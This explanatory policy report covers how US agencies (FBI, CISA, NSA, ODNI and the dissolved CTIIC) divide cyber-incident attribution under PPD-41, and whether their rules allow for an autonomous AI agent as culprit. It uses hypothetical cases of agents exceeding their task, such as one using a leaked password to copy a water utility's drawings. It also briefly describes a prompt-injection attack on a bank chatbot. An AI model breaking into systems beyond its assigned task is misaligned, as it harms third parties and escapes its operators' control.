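# Who attributes cyber incidents in the US government, and whether any body allows for an autonomous AI as the culprit

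## What it means to attribute an incident, and what it would mean to blame an AI

Attribution, in computer security, means finding out who is responsible for an intrusion. Several US federal bodies share this work. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps the victim and protects others at risk, the National Security Agency (NSA) contributes foreign intelligence, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) pools what the intelligence agencies know. They usually look for people, such as thieves, extortionists and spies, and for the governments behind some of them.

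AI agents have added another possible culprit. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task by taking steps on a computer, such as running commands, opening files and logging in to services. It can take steps its owner never asked for, sometimes including a break-in. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) mentions "numerous security incidents involving AI going rogue" among the year's causes for concern. After such an incident, somebody has to record a culprit. Whether federal rules let an official name the AI itself depends first on what attribution is meant to establish.

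### Machine, operator, director

A cyber incident can have three correct attributions at once. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, a paper in a Columbia University journal, separates attribution to a machine, to the specific perpetrator who started the activity (the operator), and to the adversary whom someone deems ultimately responsible (the director).

The machine used in an intrusion, the person who carried it out and the organization that ordered it can be far apart, as a hypothetical case shows. A water utility in Ohio discovers that someone has copied the drawings of its pumping stations. Its logs show the files going to an address in Oregon, which belongs to the home router of a dentist who has never heard of the utility. Someone took over the router months ago and has been passing traffic through it. The FBI traces the traffic from the router to a rented server, then uses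 the server's payment records and a reused nickname to identify a man abroad who breaks into networks for a living. A year later, an intelligence agency obtains messages in which a foreign military service orders the drawings from him and agrees on a price.

The router, the man and the military service are all correct answers to who did it, and each is useful to somebody different. The utility needs the router's address the same afternoon, because blocking it stops the copying. A prosecutor needs the man's identity, and the State Department needs to know which government to confront. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* argues that the relevant type of attribution depends on the decision-maker's goals. A headline that hackers "have been identified" may therefore mean that investigators have found only a router, or that they know which government was responsible.

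The evidence needed also changes as attribution moves from the machine to the operator to the director. The victim often holds the records that lead to the machine. Naming an operator requires records from other companies, and naming a director requires evidence of orders, money or motive, which may exist only in intercepted messages. ODNI's senior cyber intelligence officials wrote *A Guide to Cyber Attribution* for government analysts in this position. According to the archived web page for ODNI's *Cyber Threat Framework*, the guide combines a compendium of good analytic practice with a simple rubric for describing an attribution when information is incomplete or contradictory. Agencies had been describing cyber activity in so many ways that they struggled to understand one another consistently, according to the same page.

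Sometimes a director deliberately distances himself from the operator. *Honing Cyber Attribution* deals with states that hide their part in an attack by delegating the work to non-state agents, meaning people who act on another's behalf. The paper proposes assessing how inclined a state is to delegate, and using that to correct false positives in the more technical methods. In the Ohio case, an investigator who stopped at the man would miss any government that directed him, while one who went straight from the man to the government of the country he lives in might accuse the wrong state.

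### Target, tool, actor

AI can play three roles in a cyber incident. It can be the target, as when a thief hides instructions in a web page so that a bank's chatbot gives out account details when it processes the page. It can be a tool, as when an extortion gang has a language model write the program that locks a hospital's files. It can also be the actor, as when an agent whose owner asked it only to tidy a database breaks into a supplier's server to fetch a missing file, without anyone telling it to.

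The question of an AI culprit arises only when the AI is the actor. The thief and the gang are human perpetrators, so an investigator can record them as before, perhaps with a note about the technique.

An AI is an actor rather than a tool if neither its owner nor an outside attacker directed the intrusion, regardless of how much of the work the AI did. If a gang gave a model a list of hospitals and let it choose every step of every break-in, the AI would do nearly all the work but would still be a tool, because the gang ordered the break-ins. The tidying agent may have done nothing cleverer than try one password, but it is an actor because no one directed the intrusion. Carrying out an attack autonomously is different from starting one autonomously, but news reports use "autonomous" for both.

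Some cases are hard to classify. If an outsider plants instructions that turn a company's AI agent against a third party, the agent acts against its owner's wishes but at the outsider's direction, so it is both a target and a tool. The case is harder when an owner types "get me this data, whatever it takes" and the agent breaks into a system to get it. The owner asked for the data but did not clearly ask for a break-in, so an investigator would have to judge whether the instruction covered it.

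Two official statements from September 2026 treat AI as a tool and as a possible actor, respectively. On 23 September Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, spoke to the UN Security Council. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarizes him as pointing to law enforcement tools against "harmful uses" of the technology, a phrase that implies a user. Six days later President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on frontier models. According to Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, the accord's first layer of controls is partly meant to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", wording that does not require a human attacker. The other layers are an internal team, an outside auditor and a committee of the company's board, so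 the companies and the people they hire do the checking. Arnold & Porter's summary mentions no federal investigator.

### What "SI" means in official documents

Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026, the day of the accord, tells federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents. Agencies need not change older documents, and Arnold & Porter explains that the new term for now means the same as the old one, except where the law provides otherwise.

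Anyone looking for federal rules on AI incidents therefore has to search for both "AI" and "SI". "AI" remains the plain word for the technology, and "SI" matters only in official titles and quotations. The new name can mislead because researchers use "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses people at every mental task, as Tom's Hardware points out. In federal documents, "SI" also covers ordinary customer-service bots, so an "SI incident" need not involve such a system.

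The order's definition bears more closely on blame than the name does. It comes from an existing statute and, according to Mondaq, covers a machine-based system that can, for a set of "human-defined objectives", make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. An agent that carries out a break-in nobody asked for probably still fits, because the statute describes what a system can do with the goals people give it, and an agent that strays from its task still has that ability. Most straying agents would also be pursuing some goal that a person did set. Still, the phrase assumes that a person sets the objectives, and it may not last. The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a new legal definition.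 Only Congress can enact one.

### When nobody gave the order

In a variation on the Ohio case, the same drawings are missing, but the trail ends at a cloud server that an engineering firm in Texas rents to run an AI agent. An employee had asked the agent to estimate the cost of replacing a certain make of pump. The agent found a password that someone at the utility had left in a public file, logged in, copied the drawings and completed the estimate.

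Investigators have little trouble identifying the machine, because they have the server and the program on it, and the utility can block the address. But the program is itself the culprit. Investigators normally treat software as a tool, which they disable while searching for the person who used it. An investigator who treats the agent that way will keep looking for a person behind it.

At the level of the operator there are two candidates. The employee typed an instruction, but what he typed was a request for a cost estimate. The agent did the things an operator does: it got in, moved around and took files. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* describes the perpetrator as "often a human being pressing the keys", and "often" leaves room for something else. (The word "operator" is slippery here. In attribution it means whoever carries out the intrusion. In talk about AI it usually means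 the person or company that runs the agent, in this case the Texas firm. With a human burglar the two never collide.)

When there is nobody at the level of the director, one option for the official completing the report is to name the firm, or the developer that built the model. This is defensible because the levels refer to the party *deemed* responsible, and the law has long held people liable for harm they failed to prevent. But the entry would then mean "should have stopped this" instead of "ordered this". A foreign service that commissioned a theft would be recorded in the same way as a firm that set up its software carelessly, although sanctions suit the first and a repair or a lawsuit suits the second.

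The official can also leave the entry blank, but a blank normally means that the case is unsolved, and this one has been solved. Knowing that nobody ordered the incident is different from not knowing who ordered it. If the sponsor is unknown, the intelligence agencies keep searching for one, but if there was no sponsor, engineers should look at how the agent got its access and whether its copies elsewhere are doing the same thing. Recording both findings as a blank will also hide any pattern from people who later count such incidents.

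The strongest reason for caution about naming an AI as the culprit is that a guilty party can conveniently claim the agent acted by itself. States already use hired hackers as intermediaries, and a runaway agent would be cheaper and couldn't testify. A directed agent and an undirected one may leave identical traces on the victim's systems, such as the same login and the same copied files. To tell them apart, investigators need the agent's instructions and the log of its steps. The company that runs the agent or the one that built the model usually holds these records, so an honest finding that nobody gave the order depends on evidence from an interested party. This is a reason to demand good evidence before recording an AI as the perpetrator, but not to rule out such an entry, since investigators could then never record a true case.

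### Three questions for every mandate, form and playbook

Whether a federal body has allowed for an AI culprit comes down to three questions.

1. Does its mandate cover incidents with no human or state attacker? A mandate that depends on the harm done will cover the Texas agent, whoever or whatever caused the harm. One that speaks only of adversaries, criminals or foreign powers may not.
2. Does any of its categories name an AI as the source of an incident? A box for "AI involved" isn't enough, because an official would tick it for a poisoned chatbot and for an extortion gang's helper as well.
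3. Does any playbook set out what to do in such a case, and who does it? Advice to "investigate AI incidents" with no responsible office gets half a mark.

A body whose rules never mention AI may still be free to investigate a break-in by an AI, and it probably would. But it hasn't provided for the case, so the official on duty would have to improvise. Such a body gets a yes to the first question and a no to the next two.

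The Cyber Threat Framework, a common vocabulary that ODNI and other agencies developed starting in 2012, is a reasonable first test case. ODNI describes it as following an adversary's life cycle through four stages: preparation, engagement with the target, presence on the network, and effects and consequences. The agencies built it partly to track changes in the activities of "cyber adversaries", which suggests a narrow scope, but they also aimed to accommodate a wide variety of threat actors. The answer to the first question is therefore uncertain. The stages sort events by what happened, and an analyst could easily place the Texas agent in at least three of them, since it logged in, was present on the network, and copied the drawings. Preparation fits less well, because the agent stumbled on the password while working on something else. The answers to the second and third questions are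 no, because ODNI's description lists no AI among the sources of an attack, and the framework is a language for describing incidents that gives no instructions for handling them.

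## PPD-41: how the FBI, CISA, NSA and ODNI divide an incident

The Cyber Threat Framework gives analysts terms for describing an intrusion but doesn't assign work to agencies. Those assignments come from Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), which President Obama issued on 26 July 2016. Its main text is the White House's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), and an annex sets out the mechanics. A presidential directive is an order to the executive branch, so it binds the FBI, CISA, the NSA and ODNI but not the companies they deal with.

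PPD-41 seems to still be in effect. The Trump administration planned to review and perhaps revise it alongside a new national cyber strategy, according to PYMNTS, a business news site that cited the trade outlet Nextgov/FCW. But when the FBI published its own cyber strategy on 9 September 2026, it still cited PPD-41 as the source of its lead role in significant incidents.

### What counts as an incident

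PPD-41 defines a cyber incident as an event "occurring on or conducted through a computer network" that endangers, or is about to endanger, the integrity, confidentiality or availability of computers, networks, the information on them or the physical infrastructure they control. Data loses integrity when it is changed, confidentiality when the wrong party sees it, and availability when its owner can't get at it.

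That definition does not mention an attacker, so what the Texas engineering firm's agent did fits it easily. The agent reached the utility over a network and copied drawings that the firm had no right to see. Even the exposed password may have been an incident before the agent found it, because the definition also covers a vulnerability in "system security procedures" that a "threat source" could exploit.

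PPD-41's preamble lists four dangers to networked infrastructure: malicious activity, malfunction, human error and acts of nature. An AI agent that breaks into a utility to finish a cost estimate is hard to place among them. To the utility, the break-in looks like malicious activity. The firm's engineers might call it a malfunction, although the agent did complete its task. The utility's lawyer would probably prefer to call it human error, because somebody gave the agent too much freedom. The category does not affect whether the event counts as an incident.

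PPD-41 uses narrower wording in its passage on shared responsibility, which refers to protecting the nation from "malicious cyber activity". That phrase arguably doesn't cover a stray AI agent. But the same sentence lists "managing cyber incidents and their consequences" as a separate duty, so PPD-41 seems to treat incidents as the wider class.

A *significant* cyber incident is one that is likely to cause demonstrable harm to US national security, foreign relations or the economy, or to the public confidence, civil liberties, or health and safety of the American people. This definition doesn't mention a culprit either, but the culprit's identity can affect the harm. Drawings of a pumping station threaten national security if a foreign military service has them, but not if an engineering firm uses them for a cost estimate. So the hired hacker's theft might be significant and the agent's copying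 might not be, even though the utility lost the same files. An official judging the harm on the first day, before anyone knows who took the files, has to guess.

The definition also covers a group of related incidents that are significant only together. A thousand small break-ins by copies of one AI agent could therefore qualify even if none would alone, provided someone recognized that they were related.

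Under the annex to the White House's *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), any incident at a federal agency that meets the separate legal threshold for a "major incident" automatically counts as a significant cyber incident.

### Three jobs at the same time, and a fourth for the victim

Federal agencies pursue three "lines of effort" at once when responding to any cyber incident. An agency that is itself the victim has a fourth, managing the effects on its own operations. For significant incidents, the White House also named a lead for each.

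| Line of effort | Main tasks | Lead in a significant incident |
|---|---|---|
| Threat response | Investigate at the victim's site, collect evidence, attribute, link related incidents, find ways to disrupt the threat | Justice Department, through the FBI and the National Cyber Investigative Joint Task Force |
| Asset response | Help the victim protect its systems, find others at risk, assess the danger to a sector or region | Department of Homeland Security, through an operations center whose work now belongs to CISA |
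| Intelligence support | Share intelligence, analyze threat trends, find gaps in knowledge, help weaken adversaries | ODNI, through its Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center, since dissolved |
| Affected agency's own response | Keep operations going, protect privacy, meet legal duties, deal with staff, press and Congress | The affected agency |

PPD-41 lists "providing attribution" as a threat response activity, along with gathering evidence and linking related incidents. On paper, this makes the Justice Department responsible for finding the culprit, a duty it carries out through the FBI.

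Under PPD-41, the FBI's lead role in attribution means coordinating the work. Other agencies keep their own legal powers and control of their own people, so the CIA or the Secret Service can reach its own view of who was responsible, and the directive gives the FBI no power to overrule it. ODNI's tasks don't include attribution. The FBI may need the intelligence agencies' intercepts to determine who was responsible.

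The FBI does not lead attribution on military and intelligence networks. The annex makes the defense secretary responsible for both threat response, which includes attribution, and asset response on Defense Department networks. The Director of National Intelligence is responsible for both on the intelligence agencies' networks. If the Texas agent had entered a Pentagon system instead of a water utility, the defense secretary would have been responsible for attribution, with the FBI in support.

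PPD-41 appoints no lead for incidents below the "significant" threshold. The FBI still investigates many of them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. A single stray AI agent is more likely to cause a small incident than a national one. If the FBI investigates such an incident, it does so under a criminal law, which requires a person to charge.

### When the agencies form a Cyber UCG

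A significant incident usually needs several agencies at once, and PPD-41 provides a temporary body for that purpose, the Cyber Unified Coordination Group (Cyber UCG). The White House can order one through the National Security Council's senior committees or through the Cyber Response Group, a policy body that includes more than a dozen departments and agencies. Two or more of those agencies can also request one. A UCG must form when a significant incident affects an infrastructure operator that the Homeland Security secretary has identified as one where a cyber incident could have catastrophic regional or national effects.

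None of these triggers depends on who or what caused the incident. If the Ohio utility were on the Homeland Security list and the copying counted as significant, a UCG would have to form even if everybody already knew the culprit was a cost-estimating program.

The group normally consists of the three lead agencies plus the agency responsible for the affected industry, which for water is the Environmental Protection Agency. It can also include state governments, foreign counterparts and private companies "as required by the scope, nature, and facts" of the incident. In an AI case, the obvious companies to invite would be the developer or the operator. Both are interested parties, and PPD-41 has no rule on conflicts of interest among the group's members.

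The UCG dissolves when the response no longer needs more than one agency. The chair of the Cyber Response Group must then order a review, with a report due within 30 days, and agencies must change their plans where the report shows a need. An agency that mishandled its first case of an AI acting without human direction would have to fix its procedures after the review, but only if the incident was big enough to have had a UCG.

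PPD-41 does not assign anyone the job of publicly naming a culprit. The UCG coordinates "consistent, accurate, and appropriate communications", and the Cyber Response Group considers the policy implications of public messages. The FBI can identify the culprit months before the White House decides whether to name anyone.

### The NSA's place

PPD-41 mentions the NSA only in its annex, which lists it among the bodies whose senior officials generally sit on the Cyber Response Group. The agency's influence on attribution comes from outside the directive, chiefly from signals intelligence, the interception of communications and other electronic signals.

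The NSA's authority for that work comes largely from the White House's *Executive Order 12333* (1981), which President George W. Bush amended in 2008. The order's clause on the NSA, reproduced in emptywheel's *2008’s New and Improved EO 12333*, allows the agency to collect and share signals intelligence "for foreign intelligence and counterintelligence purposes". The FBI might, then, ask the NSA to find out what was behind the Texas break-in.

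The order's preamble describes the information the country needs as concerning "foreign powers, organizations, and persons, and their agents". In the 1981 order, "agents" means people who act for a foreign power, not software. An American firm ran the program on a server it rented, an American employee gave it the task, and the victim was an American utility, so there is no foreign target for intelligence collection. Counterintelligence doesn't help much either. As the FBI's strategy summarizes that part of the order, it concerns espionage, intelligence collection and sabotage "conducted for or on behalf of foreign powers", and the program was acting for an employee who wanted a price for a pump.

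Under the order, the NSA's role depends on who runs or directs the agent. If the firm were in Singapore, its activities would be those of a foreign organization, and the NSA could gather intelligence on them even if nobody there had ordered the break-in. If a foreign service had planted instructions that turned the Texas agent against the utility, the NSA could look for that service, although the AI would then be a tool. The NSA has least to offer when an American company's agent acts on nobody's instructions.

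The NSA could still search the foreign intelligence it already holds for signs of a hidden director. Finding none would be only weak evidence that there was no director, because a careful foreign service would also leave no signs.

The NSA has a broader role when an incident affects a national security system, meaning a government system used for military, intelligence or classified work. In June 2026 Trump replaced the older rules on these systems with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), which makes the NSA's director their National Manager. The National Manager recommends responses to incidents affecting these systems across the government, and can issue an emergency directive requiring an agency to take "any lawful action" to protect such a system.

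Such a directive may be based on intelligence that an adversary can and intends to attack, or on a known or reasonably suspected "threat, vulnerability, or risk" that substantially threatens the systems' security, even if no adversary is involved. The power also covers systems that a contractor operates for an agency. If a contractor's AI agent began opening files unrelated to its work on a classified network, the NSA's director could order the agency to cut it off without first establishing whether anyone had told it to open them. The power is meant to protect systems and carries no duty to decide who was to blame.

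The memorandum also gave the National Manager 60 days to propose new standards for reporting incidents on these systems, including the threshold at which an agency must report. Whether a misbehaving AI agent would meet that threshold depends on those standards, which the memorandum does not set.

The NSA is most visible as a co-signer. It issues public advisories about particular threats with the FBI and CISA, and it joined the three lead agencies in signing the best-known statement by a Cyber UCG.

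### SolarWinds, December 2020 to April 2021

In December 2020 the government learned that intruders had inserted malicious code into updates of Orion, network management software made by SolarWinds. On 16 December the FBI, CISA and ODNI announced a Cyber Unified Coordination Group (UCG), citing a presidential policy directive (Marañon, 2020, *Joint Intelligence Community Statement on the SolarWinds Orion Cyber Incident*).

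The four bodies then divided the work roughly along the lines of PPD-41. The FBI identified victims, and collected and analyzed evidence to establish who was responsible. CISA had already ordered civilian agencies to disconnect or power down the affected Orion products, and it later published technical alerts and a free detection tool. ODNI coordinated the intelligence agencies and directed collection to fill gaps in what they knew. The NSA contributed intelligence and technical advice, including guidance for owners of national security systems and defense contractors.

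On 5 January 2021 the agencies issued a joint statement on the SolarWinds compromise. The UCG consisted of the FBI, CISA and ODNI "with support from NSA", and its work pointed to "an Advanced Persistent Threat (APT) actor, likely Russian in origin" (CISA, *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)*, 2021). An APT is a skilled group that stays inside networks for a long time, and officials usually use the term for state-backed groups. The statement held this actor responsible for "most or all" of the recently discovered compromises (Marañon, *Joint Intelligence Community Statement on ‘Likely Russian’ Role in SolarWinds Incident*, 2021). The agencies also believed that the campaign was "an intelligence gathering effort" (The Independent, *Federal agencies warn SolarWinds hack ‘likely Russian in origin’*).

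"Likely Russian in origin" describes where the operators probably came from without identifying who gave the order. The remark about intelligence gathering suggests a government was involved, since criminals usually want money, but the agencies named no ministry or service. Dark Reading's *FBI, CISA, NSA & ODNI Cite Russia in Joint Statement on 'Serious'* mentions that some experts already suspected the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. It also notes that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo had blamed Russia before the joint statement came out; PPD-41 did not govern a cabinet member's public statements.

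Attribution in a case this large also involves a lot of sorting. About 18,000 customers were exposed through Orion, according to Dark Reading, but the UCG had found follow-on activity in the networks of far fewer, including fewer than ten federal agencies. Investigators had to work out which exposed organizations the intruders had actually entered before they could see what those victims had in common.

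The FBI led the investigation and four bodies signed the preliminary finding, but the White House named the SVR as the culprit. It did so on 15 April 2021, about four months after the UCG formed, when it announced sanctions against Russia and cited the intelligence agencies' high confidence in the attribution. The NSA, CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory the same day on software flaws that the SVR was exploiting.

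If an undirected AI agent had carried out the Orion break-in, some of this work would have been the same. The FBI would still have collected the victims' logs, and CISA would still have told agencies to disconnect the software. But ODNI and the NSA would have looked for a foreign service that wasn't involved. A company that wasn't one of the victims would have held the agent's logs, and nobody in the SolarWinds response was assigned to get them. Describing the break-in as "likely American in origin" would have been accurate if the agent belonged to a California company, but most readers would have taken the phrase as an accusation of something else.

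### Somebody to pursue

PPD-41's definition of an incident covers an intrusion by an undirected AI, and so do its triggers for a UCG. Threat response is harder to apply when there is no human attacker, partly because of the directive's text and partly because of how the FBI understands its job.

Most of the tasks in PPD-41 would work if the culprit were an autonomous AI agent. An agent can leave evidence, its break-ins can be linked, and an investigator can warn other victims. But investigating "at the affected entity's site" fits the Texas case badly, because the best evidence there is at the firm that ran the agent. PPD-41 doesn't define an affected entity. If the firm counted as one, federal responders would generally have to defer to it about notifying other affected companies and the public, a courtesy meant for victims. Identifying "threat pursuit" opportunities also fits badly, because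 the phrase suggests a culprit who can flee.

PPD-41 gives the lead to the Justice Department, acting through the FBI, on the grounds that such incidents "often" involve at least "the possibility of a nation-state actor" or some other link to national security. Almost any serious intrusion meets this loose condition on the first day, when nobody has ruled anything out. The FBI keeps the lead even after investigators establish that no state or criminal was involved, and PPD-41 provides no handover to a body that deals with faulty software.

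The FBI's own strategy fits the Texas case less well than the directive does. The bureau's stated mission in cyberspace is to "impose cost on cyber adversaries", and the strategy describes two kinds of adversary, state-sponsored operators and profit-driven criminals. It treats AI as a tool that those adversaries use to speed up attacks and that the bureau will use itself, including to support attribution. It does not mention an AI that attacks on its own account. The objective devoted to attribution assumes that the culprits are hiding, whether behind government bodies, hackers-for-hire or stolen infrastructure.

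Brett Leatherman, who heads the FBI's Cyber Division, made the same assumption when he announced the strategy. "Every adversary depends on people, structure, tools, and money," he said, according to MeriTalk's *FBI Releases New Cyber Strategy*, and the FBI arrests and extradites adversaries it can reach. For those it can't, it takes their infrastructure, seizes their funds and dismantles their tools. Part of this would work against a stray AI agent, since the FBI could have the rented server shut down. But there would be nobody to extradite, and seizing funds would hurt a firm that wanted a cost estimate. These penalties make sense against an adversary who would consider them before attacking again.

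The FBI would probably still investigate such a case, because it can't know at the outset that no person was behind it, and the hacking statute gives it wide authority to find out. The strategy also calls for holding to account "the enterprises that support" the actors responsible. In context these are front companies and service providers, but an investigator could stretch the phrase to cover a careless operator. The process is more likely to fail at the end of the investigation. If the bureau proved that nobody ordered the intrusion, it would have no obvious next step, because the usual steps are arrest, sanctions and disruption.

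CISA's work applies more easily to an incident caused by an AI. Asset response means helping the victim and warning others at risk, and it doesn't require a culprit. A CISA engineer would close the hole in the utility's system the same way whether a hired hacker or an AI agent had come through it. However, CISA is shifting its priorities toward adversaries. Its strategy of 26 October 2026 calls for giving lower priority to "threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*. Such approaches prepare for harm whatever its cause, which would suit a stray agent best. The strategy also puts resources where disruption would do the most damage, so an AI inside a power grid's controls would still get CISA's attention, but one inside a small supplier might not.

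PPD-41 does not name an AI as a source of incidents, which is unsurprising for a 2016 directive, and it contains no procedure for incidents caused by one. It does assign responsibility to the FBI, so it counts as a partial yes on the question about playbooks.

### The response plan that stayed a draft

PPD-41 ordered the Department of Homeland Security to write the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which was supposed to give fuller instructions and first appeared in 2016. The National Cybersecurity Strategy of 2023 called for an update, and CISA's *NCIRP 2024 Fact Sheet* (2023) scheduled its approval and publication for the end of 2024. That December, CISA published only a draft for public comment.

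The comment period on the draft closed on 14 February 2025. CISA's web page for the project, *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*, still offered the draft for download months later. CISA does not appear to have published a final version since, so the 2016 plan remains the only finished one.

CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft that CISA did not finish, would have left attribution with the FBI. In the draft, the FBI "investigates, attributes, and disrupts malicious cyber activity". This is plainer than PPD-41, which lists attribution as one activity in a category and then gives the category a lead. The draft also spreads the work more widely, with CISA, ODNI and the departments responsible for each industry helping to identify culprits. A joint assessment of the incident's scale and impact is intended partly to support attribution.

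The draft is narrower than the directive it implements about who or what can be the culprit. It copies PPD-41's definition of an incident word for word, so the plan could still apply to an AI-caused intrusion that was severe enough. But the relevant task is to "investigate and identify perpetrating threat actors" so that law enforcement can "pursue and/or prosecute" them, and the executive summary describes investigators attributing an incident in order to "hold the perpetrators accountable". PPD-41's preamble lists malfunction and human error alongside malicious activity, but these tasks don't cover either. The text doesn't mention AI, even as a tool, although CISA gathered material for it as late as October 2024.

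A victim could still get help under the draft without anyone naming a culprit. A separate law, the Cyber Response and Recovery Act, lets the Homeland Security secretary declare a significant incident, which opens a fund that CISA administers. According to CISA, the incident must be significant and other resources must be insufficient. The declaration lapses after 120 days unless the secretary renews it, and attribution can easily take longer, as it did for SolarWinds.

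In the draft, CISA also committed to writing further documents, including "contingency-specific plans" for situations that the general plan doesn't cover in detail. Instructions for an intrusion that no person directed would fit there. The draft's list of follow-on work includes training, exercises, a process for scoring severity and a template for public statements, but has no entry for AI.

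## CTIIC: the intelligence lead that was dissolved

PPD-41 assigns intelligence support to ODNI, acting through the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center (CTIIC). In August 2025 ODNI announced that it was merging CTIIC into other offices. The change matters for identifying an AI culprit because a finding that nobody ordered an intrusion depends on several agencies comparing what they know, which was CTIIC's job.

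### Why the White House created it

President Obama ordered the Director of National Intelligence to set up CTIIC on 25 February 2015. The idea came from counterterrorism, where agencies had held separate pieces of the same plot before the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to the White House's *Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center* (2015), the center would combine the agencies' intelligence so that policymakers had a single view of foreign cyber threats, "their severity, and potential attribution".

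ODNI's *Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center CTIIC 90-Day Status Report*, a plan for the new office, describes a large daily output of agency reports that were hard to combine. Two agencies might describe different aspects of one threat, publish at different intervals, and withhold details such as the victim's name for legitimate reasons. CTIIC would put these accounts side by side in a common vocabulary and point out what nobody knew.

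Under the plan, CTIIC would also combine technical reports about intruders with what the agencies knew about foreign leaders' decisions. Both were needed because a senior foreign official usually orders a state's cyber activity and someone else carries it out.

The office had about 50 staff from other departments. The law firm McDonald Hopkins, in *White House announces new cyber threat agency*, put its cost at $35 million and noted that Obama could create it without congressional approval. He relied on a 2004 law that let the Director of National Intelligence set up intelligence centers. Because the office existed only by executive decision, a later administration could easily close it.

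### What it did and did not do

Obama's memorandum *Establishment of the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center* (Federal Register, 2015) gave CTIIC five duties. It had to analyze intelligence from all sources, give the government's other cyber centers the intelligence they needed, and oversee the systems for sharing it. It also had to make sure agencies lowered the classification of warning signs so companies could use them, and support joint plans against foreign threats.

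CTIIC did not collect intelligence, run incident responses or direct investigations. Under its original terms, it also did not deal directly with American companies about cyber threats. An FBI agent and a CISA engineer would have visited the Ohio utility, and their agencies would have passed what they learned to CTIIC.

ODNI planned a daily summary of foreign threats and a separate Cyber Event Report on any especially serious incident. The event report would combine intelligence about foreign activity with facts from the investigation and the response. Departments outside the intelligence community could supply information directly or through employees posted to CTIIC, who kept their home agency's legal powers. An FBI employee could combine case information with an NSA intercept without ODNI gaining any power to investigate.

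The rule against dealing with companies seems to have loosened over time. By 2025 CTIIC was arranging monthly classified briefings for infrastructure operators, according to The Cipher Brief's *Cutting Cyber Intelligence Undermines National Security*, an opinion article against the closure. CTIIC also ran Sentinel Horizon, a single contract that gave all federal agencies access to commercial threat intelligence. These programs spread warnings, while other agencies remained responsible for helping particular victims.

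### The lead role, assigned twice

In 2016 the White House made CTIIC the channel for intelligence support. An intelligence official told Federal Times that ODNI's picture of the threat could also help to "degrade or mitigate adversary threat capabilities" (*White House issues cyber response policy*, 2016). The phrase comes from PPD-41 and presupposes an adversary.

The FBI remained responsible for attribution, but CTIIC contributed to it. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to study cyber defense, credited the center with analysis and coordination "necessary for rapid and accurate attribution", according to The Cipher Brief. The commission urged Congress to write CTIIC into law and increase its funding, but Congress only increased the funding.

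*National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (Biden, 2024) assigned the role again on 30 April 2024. In significant incidents involving critical infrastructure, the Director of National Intelligence was to lead intelligence support "acting through the Director" of CTIIC. Less than sixteen months later, ODNI announced that it would dissolve the center, although two presidential documents still assigned it work.

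### The case for closing it, and the objections

Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, announced the reorganization as "ODNI 2.0". ODNI's fact sheet gives two reasons for ending CTIIC. Parts of the National Intelligence Council (NIC), the senior analysts who write the intelligence agencies' joint assessments, already monitored cyber threats, and numerous other executive-branch bodies already coordinated cyber issues. The center's "core functions and expertise" would go to the NIC and to Mission Integration, another part of ODNI. The fact sheet calls this "refocusing" and "descoping", but officials and outside critics took it as a closure.

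ODNI expected dissolving CTIIC to save about $10 million a year, out of more than $700 million for the whole plan. It gave two figures for its overall staff cut: "nearly 50%" in the fact sheet and "over 40%" by the end of September 2025 in Gabbard's press release. Defense One's *ODNI to shrink further under new reorganization plan* reported slightly under 2,000 employees at the start of the administration and around 1,500 in August, with another 200 to go, which works out to a cut of about 35 percent. None of these figures shows how many CTIIC analysts kept their jobs. Three of the center's most senior leaders had already left that year, according to The Cipher Brief.

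CTIIC's own plan partly supports the claim of redundancy, since it called for the center to build on reports that other agencies had already written. A staff of fifty that mostly combines other people's work is an obvious target for a director who wants a smaller office. Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the reorganization and had already proposed capping all of ODNI at 650 full-time staff.

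Unnamed current and former officials in Defense One's *ODNI expected to shrink counterintelligence, counterterror centers* say CTIIC mattered because it combined many agencies' information into high-confidence conclusions fit for Congress and the public. They credit cooperation among CTIIC, the FBI, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center and others with helping to uncover Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed campaign of data theft. One official expected some findings to be "left on the cutting-room floor". Foreign partners had also begun to share less after the wider cuts, mostly because they no longer knew whom to call.

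It's hard to tell from this how much CTIIC itself contributed, because the officials are anonymous and several bodies share the credit for Salt Typhoon. But ODNI's fact sheet doesn't answer the officials' main objection. Monitoring cyber threats in general is a different job from assembling a single account of one intrusion while it is still going on, and ODNI has not said publicly whether the NIC took on the second job.

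The NIC's independence is also a worry. Defense One reported that Gabbard fired two of its top officials in May 2025, after the council produced an assessment that contradicted Trump's claims about Venezuela's president. Cyber attributions can be politically unwelcome too, whether they point to a foreign government or a prominent American company.

### Who does the work now

ODNI still formally leads intelligence support, because PPD-41 names it as the lead agency and CTIIC only as the channel. Trump doesn't appear to have publicly amended that passage or the matching one in the 2024 memorandum. ODNI named two destinations for CTIIC's functions but no successor unit or responsible official, and it doesn't seem to have publicly named either by December 2026. The Director of National Intelligence's task force on AI is a separate assignment.

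In December 2025, Congress repealed the director's power to establish new national intelligence centers, which had been used to create CTIIC, in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). A later director would need another legal basis to bring the center back.

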